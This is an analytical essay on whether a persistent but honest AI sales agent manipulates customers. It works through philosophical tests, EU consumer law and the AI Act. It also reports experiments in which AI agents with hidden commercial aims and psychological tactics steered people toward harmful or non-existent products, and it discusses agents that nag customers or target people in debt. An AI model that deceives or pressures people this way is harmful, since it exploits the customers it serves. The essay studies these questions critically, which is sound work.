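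An agent that tells only truths could still hide how its words influence the customer. Cohen describes research on people asking to jump the queue for a photocopier. They succeeded more often when they gave a reason, even an empty one such as "because I have to make some copies". A sales agent could say "I'm asking again because I'd like you to have this plan". If that worked only because the customer failed to notice that it was no reason, it would meet Strudler's condition. We can assume that our agent asks without giving an empty reason.

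### What it costs to refuse

Suppose the plan is worth 20 less to the customer than its price. Suppose also that they expect five more requests if they refuse, and that the annoyance of each is as bad for them as losing 5. Refusing would leave them 25 worse off and buying only 20, so it is rational to give in and buy.

The pressure test classifies this as manipulation, because the agent makes things worse for a customer who doesn't comply, but not enough to amount to coercion. The mistake test doesn't classify it as manipulation, because the customer has no false beliefs, is no more annoyed than the situation warrants, and does what they judge to be best.

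If the customer expects only three more requests, refusing brings a total annoyance of 15, which is less than the loss from buying, so they should refuse. If they buy anyway, they act against their own judgement, which meets the mistake test. An agent can therefore avoid being classed as manipulative under that test by annoying the customer more. In general, giving in is a mistake only if $nc < L$, where $n$ is the number of requests still to come, $c$ is the annoyance from each and $L$ is the loss from buying.

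Whether giving in is rational also depends on how many more requests the customer expects. Someone who knows that exactly five are coming should give in at once or not at all, because after two refusals only 15 of annoyance remains. Most customers don't know the number. If they still expect five more after every refusal, giving in remains rational however long they have held out.

An honest agent could say how many times it intends to ask. If it plans to ask once, the customer can refuse at a cost of 5, but if it plans to ask five times, the announcement sounds rather like a threat. Openness works well against hidden influence, but here it may only confirm to the customer that continuing to refuse will have a high cost.

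An easy way out is more useful. The table assumes that the customer still values the plan at 20 less than its price when they buy it.

| How the customer can refuse | Cost of refusing | Better choice | Pressure test | Mistake test, if they buy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sit through five more requests | 25 | Buy | Met | Not met |
| Sit through three more requests | 15 | Refuse | Met | Met |
| Leave the chat and lose a place in the repair queue | 8 | Refuse | Met | Met |
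| Close the chat at no cost | 0 | Refuse | Not met | Met |

In the last row there is no pressure, however often the agent is prepared to ask. But a button that closes the chat doesn't guarantee that people can leave without discomfort. The experiment with companion apps suggested that some people find it rude to walk away from a conversation, even with software.

The Friday deadline is harder to classify as pressure. A customer who refuses loses the discount, but is no worse off than if the agent had never made contact. If the company instead raised the price of an existing customer's repairs unless they took the plan by Friday, the deadline would be just as real, but refusing would leave the customer worse off than before. To apply the pressure test, we have to specify the baseline for measuring what the customer loses by refusing. A real deadline also gives the customer a reason to decide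 soon, whereas a sixth identical request adds no new reason.

### Whether giving in is a mistake

Noggle's 2025 account counts pressure as manipulative only if it gets people to act against their own judgement, so the mistake test excludes the customer who faces five more requests. Noggle had already proposed this condition in *Pressure, trickery, and a unified account of manipulation* (2020) to explain why people use the word "manipulation" for both trickery and pressure.

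As Cohen summarises the argument, there are two ways to make it rational for people to do what you want. You can make compliance so beneficial that it becomes their best option, or make refusal so harmful that compliance becomes their least bad one. Noggle holds that manipulative pressure instead relies on people overreacting to an incentive and choosing the lesser good.

This fits a lot of real selling. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy mentions Michael Cholbi's suggestion that resisting temptation wears people down until they form intentions that don't reflect their considered values. A sixth request may succeed because the customer is tired, not because they have weighed the total annoyance against 20.

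Cohen doubts that all manipulative pressure works this way. One of his counterexamples is the camping trip, in which a parent sensibly gives in to avoid disappointing the children. In another, you are wavering between two options, and a friend can see that you will end up choosing x, which is better by your own standards. The friend worries that x may soon be unavailable, so hurries and prods you until you shout "Okay, okay, okay, I'll choose x!" You have made the right choice and agree with it, but Cohen says your friend manipulated you.

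In a sales version of this case, the boiler plan is worth 10 *more* to the customer than its price. The customer knows this but can't bring themselves to decide, and the agent's repeated requests get them to buy before Friday. The case still meets the pressure test but not the mistake test. A defender of Noggle could say that the indecision was the mistake and the agent helped correct it. That describes the outcome fairly, but it won't satisfy someone who thinks manipulation concerns how people are treated along the way.

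Cohen also argues that both the kind and the size of an incentive matter. Withdrawing encouragement may weigh on someone as heavily as withdrawing welfare payments, but the first is more likely to seem manipulative and the second coercive. Similarly, charging customers 25 for refusing a plan would be close to extortion, while we would call five annoying requests nagging, even though they burden customers equally.

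He also argues, less convincingly for this case, that social life is full of pressures and that it is healthy to give way to some of them, even when doing so isn't strictly optimal. That seems right when a neighbour wants you to buy a raffle ticket, but a customer has much less reason to make a habit of giving way to a company's software.

De Marco and Davies announced in *Journal of Practical Ethics new content alert* that the argument will continue in a September 2026 issue, in which Noggle and Cohen respond to each other. Comments by four other authors are due to follow in March 2027.

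Noggle could accept that the agent in the invented example pesters the customer without manipulating them. But almost everyone counts nagging as a manipulative tactic, so the mistake test would then explain pressure less well than it explains trickery.

### Persistent arguments and an upset doctor

Marcia Baron treats manipulativeness as a vice of excess, the habit of trying too hard, or in the wrong ways, to influence what other people do. The opposite vice is failing to speak up when someone needs advice, such as when a drunk friend is about to drive home. The sales agent seems to be at the excessive end.

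The encyclopedia's counterexample is someone who keeps offering rational arguments to a person who has every right to decide for themselves and has made clear that the arguments are unwelcome. This is too much influence, but it doesn't seem to be manipulation.

To compare this persistent arguer with our agent, suppose one version of the agent gives a new and sound reason each time it asks, while the other only repeats the request. Each request causes the customer 5 units of annoyance in both versions, so the pressure test flags both. If the encyclopedia is right about the arguer, flagging the version that gives reasons is a false positive.

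A new argument can change what the customer thinks the plan is worth, while mere repetition can only make refusing more unpleasant. But if the customer buys just to make the arguments stop, their content has made no difference, and they have worked in the same way as nagging. We therefore need to know why the customer gave in. The indifference test depends instead on the seller's motive, and classifies even sound arguments as manipulative if the seller picked them because they sell.

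Faden, Beauchamp and King describe a doctor who will be upset if the patient refuses a drug. This is a different kind of pressure. It comes from the doctor's role and authority, so the doctor doesn't need to ask twice. An AI agent that sells boiler plans has no such authority, and it could not honestly claim to be upset unless it had feelings. If the patient's own doctor recommended a paid health plan in the same words as the agent, the patient could find it awkward to refuse, even if they were free to leave the room.

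In Kligman and Culver's account of manipulative pressure, influence becomes manipulative when the influencer's main purpose shifts from convincing people in good faith to getting their agreement by pressing on what the influencer takes to be the "manipulable features" of their motivation. An agent could therefore be persuading with the first request and manipulating by the sixth, even if the wording never changed.

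A seller who understands those features may need to ask only once. In Cohen's example, a beggar follows a family until they enter a shop selling expensive chocolates, then asks the father for money in front of his children. The father often gives to charity, wants to set a good example and would be embarrassed to refuse. He acts on his own values and makes no obvious mistake, but Cohen thinks the beggar has manipulated him. An agent that waited for a similar moment to offer its plan could tell the truth, accept a refusal politely and still sell more than the one that nags.

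### Where pressure becomes coercion

Kligman and Culver call pressure coercion only when we could not expect *any* rational person to resist it. By that standard, the agent has not coerced our customer, even though it is rational for them to give in when refusing has a disutility of 25 and buying has a disutility of 20. Someone for whom each request had a disutility of only 3 would face a total of 15 and should refuse. If the agent telephoned every ten minutes through the night, hardly anyone could be expected to hold out, and "nagging" would no longer adequately describe the pressure.

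Cohen notes that philosophers have drawn the line in at least two places, where the pressure becomes irresistible and where the influencer becomes mainly responsible for the choice. These can differ, because if a company designed its agent to exhaust people, we might hold it mainly responsible for a sale even if the customer could have resisted the sixth request.

Some philosophers draw the line by what the influencer changes. Joseph Raz holds that coercion interferes with people's options, whereas manipulation "perverts the way" they reach decisions. Claudia Mills similarly counts as manipulation only some of the influences that alter a person's inner situation. A nagging agent takes away the option of refusing and being left in peace, but may leave the customer's reasoning untouched. On these views, the agent is not manipulating the customer who calmly compares 25 with 20.

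The encyclopedia discusses a case from Joel Rudinow that counts against using the word so narrowly. A man who wants a bed in a psychiatric ward pretends to be suicidal. He fools a police officer, who takes him to the hospital and asks the staff to admit him. The psychiatrist isn't fooled, but the hospital's rules require her to admit him at the officer's request. It seems natural to say that he manipulated them both, although he changed only the officer's beliefs. If so, showing that the customer understood everything and reasoned well isn't enough to clear our agent of manipulation.

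### Baked cookies and tiresome cancellations

Two other commercial tactics work on people who recognise them. One is an estate agent baking cookies before a viewing so that the house smells homely, an example Klenk takes from Anne Barnhill. The buyers may be fully aware of the trick. The other is the "roach motel", a service that is easy to join and tedious to cancel.

| | Repeated requests | Baked cookies | Tiresome cancellation |
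|---|---|---|---|
| Hidden-influence test | Not met | Not met if buyers recognise the trick | Not met if the user knows why it is hard |
| Pressure test | Met if leaving is costly | Not met | Met |
| Mistake test | Met if refusing would have cost less than buying | Met if the smell makes buyers overvalue the house | Met if cancelling would have cost less than staying |
| Indifference test | Met | Met | Met |

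The cookies put no pressure on buyers, since there is no penalty for ignoring the smell. If they work, they probably make buyers feel more at home than the house itself justifies. A buyer can know this and still offer more, just as an author can see through a compliment and still feel proud. If the buyer enjoys the smell but offers the same amount as before, the mistake test has only an attempt to classify.

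The subscription is closer to the nagging agent. Suppose it costs 10 a month, the user no longer wants it, and cancelling takes 25 worth of effort. Every month, the user compares 10 with 25 and puts off cancelling. This is a mistake, because paying 10 doesn't remove the need to cancel later. After a year, the user has paid 120 to avoid 25 worth of effort. But if the subscription ends by itself in two months, staying costs only 20, so letting it run is rational. The mistake test then no longer applies, although the cancellation page is just as tiresome.

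Sunstein calls such obstacles "sludge", meaning deliberate efforts to make something harder than necessary so that fewer people do it. A bank that asks for proof of identity before closing an account may impose the same 25 of effort to stop thieves from closing other people's accounts. The pressure test can't separate the bank from the roach motel if it measures only effort. The indifference test doesn't clearly separate them either, because a security check isn't there to show customers reasons. Sunstein's definition does separate them, because it depends on whether the obstacle is needed and why it is there.

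### Undue influence in consumer law

Courts also have to decide when selling becomes too pushy. The European Union's Unfair Commercial Practices Directive prohibits "aggressive" practices. According to Beinsured's *Court of Justice of the EU will deal with concluding distance contracts*, a practice can be aggressive if undue influence limits the average consumer's freedom of choice and may lead them to a wrong decision. Undue influence means using an advantage over the consumer to pressure them.

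The Court of Justice applied this definition in 2019 to the telephone company Orange Polska, which sent couriers to customers' homes with contracts to sign. According to *ECJ in Orange Polska* (2019), a Polish court had asked whether making consumers take their final decision in the courier's presence was aggressive. The Court held that it was not always aggressive. Agence Europe's *Court clarifies notion of unfair commercial practice in contracts* reports that the deciding factor for the Court was whether consumers had been able to read the terms before the visit, for instance on the company's website.

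According to the summary by Vogel & Vogel (2019), the practice becomes aggressive if the courier makes consumers uncomfortable or confuses their thinking about the decision, for example by announcing that any delay in signing will mean less favourable terms.

This matters for our agent because its Friday deadline is an announcement of this kind. The announcement in the example doesn't have to be false. Mentioning a real deadline once to a customer who has had the terms for a week seems unobjectionable. But if the customer hasn't yet seen the terms and the agent repeats the deadline after every refusal, the fact that the deadline is real may not be enough to justify this.

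The legal test resembles the pressure test but adds two conditions. First, the seller must use an advantage over the consumer. Our agent plainly has one if the customer would lose a place in the repair queue by leaving, but the advantage is much less clear if the customer could close the chat without losing anything. Second, the law considers how the average consumer would respond. If most people's discomfort were only 3 per request, their total would be 15 and they would refuse. A customer who minds more and gives in might then have no legal claim, even though they count as manipulated under the pressure test.

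An annex to the directive lists practices that are always unfair, including persistent and unwanted solicitations by telephone, email or other remote media. An agent that keeps contacting a customer who has told it to stop could break this rule without deceiving anyone, and a court would not have to decide whether it was rational for the customer to give in.

### Lawful persuasion under the AI Act

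Article 5 of the EU's AI Act sets a higher threshold. It prohibits AI systems that use purposefully manipulative or deceptive techniques, or exploit certain vulnerabilities, to distort people's behaviour in ways likely to cause significant harm. The European Commission's guidelines on these prohibitions, published on 4 February 2025, are not binding (Pingen, 2025, *Guidelines on Prohibited AI Practices*).

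Inside Privacy's *European Commission Guidelines on Prohibited AI Practices* reports that the distortion must go beyond "lawful persuasion" to be prohibited. According to the law firm Wiggin, the system's transparency matters, as does whether its design undermines people's autonomy. The prohibitions target only practices likely to cause serious harm.

Our agent's conduct is probably lawful, because it discloses what it is and what it earns, and an unnecessary boiler plan is not a serious harm. Now suppose the agent sells an expensive loan just as openly and persistently, and the company directs it to people already in debt. The harm could be serious, and the company would be exploiting their financial situation. The guidelines' examples include an algorithm that targets people in low-income postcodes for predatory financial products. The company's honesty would still help it answer a charge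 of deception, but not one of exploiting vulnerable people.

Whether the article covers our agent depends largely on what "manipulative techniques" means. *Strengthening the EU AI Act* (Franklin, Moreira Tomei and Gorman, 2023) comments on an earlier draft of the article and recommends defining such techniques by incentive, intent and covertness. Our agent would fall outside that definition because it acts openly. But the paper treats covertness as a proxy with exceptions, such as guilt trips, and nagging could be another.

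They also propose that an informed decision requires comprehension, accurate information, an understanding of the AI's influence, and the absence of manipulation. Our customer meets the first three conditions, so whether the decision was informed depends on whether the agent manipulated the customer, which is the question we started with.

### Experiments on agents that steer purchases

The best-known experiment on AI agents that steer people's purchases tested a much less honest seller. In *Human Decision-making is Susceptible to AI-driven Manipulation*, Sabour, Liu and colleagues (2025) assigned 233 people to imagined financial or emotional decisions. Each scenario had one good option and three harmful ones. In the financial scenarios, the harmful options included a product that did not exist and one that would make the buyer dependent on it. Participants rated the options, talked to an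 AI agent and rated them again.

One agent tried to help, another had a hidden aim of steering people towards a harmful option, and a third had a hidden aim and a list of psychological tactics. The table shows the results for financial decisions.

| | Helpful agent | Hidden aim | Hidden aim and tactics |
|---|---|---|---|
| Decisions that shifted to a harmful option | 28.3% | 61.4% | 59.6% |
| Decisions that shifted to the best option | 31.7% | 5.3% | 4.4% |
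| Participants who found the agent helpful | 97.5% | 86.8% | 78.9% |
| Participants who mentioned an ulterior motive | 0% | 13.2% | 28.9% |

The paper's abstract gives slightly different figures for harmful shifts, 35.8 per cent with the helpful agent and 62.3 per cent with the agent that had only the hidden aim. The difference between the agents is large in both sets of figures.

We can't learn much about an honest seller from these results. An agent that told only the truth could not recommend a product that doesn't exist, and one that disclosed its commission would not pass as a neutral adviser. The experiment also involved little pressure. In 29.8 per cent of its replies in the financial scenarios, the third agent tried to induce pleasure, and in 23.1 per cent it used diversion. It used urgency in only 3.0 per cent and guilt in 2.4 per cent. The choices were also hypothetical, so no participant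 had to decide whether ending an unpleasant conversation was worth real money.

People mentioned ulterior motives about twice as often when the agent had a list of tactics, but made harmful shifts at nearly the same rate. Noticing ulterior motives may therefore not have protected them much. This evidence is weak, because the researchers did not ask directly about ulterior motives, and the people who noticed them may not be the ones who changed their minds.

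The 2026 experiment in *The Hidden Puppet Master* was larger. Each of its 1,035 participants chose an everyday question and exchanged five to ten rounds of messages with GPT-4o. Some versions of the model had a hidden commercial aim, such as promoting paid apps to a person who asked whether mental health apps help. The researchers measured how much people's agreement with certain statements changed on a scale from 0 to 100. One such statement was that paid mental health tools are generally more effective than free practices.

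Existing methods for detecting manipulative tactics in the conversations did not predict how far people's beliefs moved. Language models asked to predict the change directly did better, with correlations of about 0.3 to 0.5, where 1 would be perfect. But the experiment measured beliefs, not purchases, and a customer can buy a plan to end a conversation without changing their mind about it.

Neither experiment included an agent that disclosed a commercial aim. Disclosure could make a sales agent less effective, because people would discount its advice, or more effective, because candour can win people over. It did so when researchers volunteered their reason for preselecting an option.

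An experiment closer to our case would separately vary whether the agent discloses its commission and whether it asks again after a refusal. Buyers would spend real money and say afterwards what they thought the product was worth. If repeated requests increased sales but not that valuation, the extra sales would probably be due to pressure. Giving some buyers a button that ended the conversation immediately would show how much of the pressure came from the difficulty of leaving.
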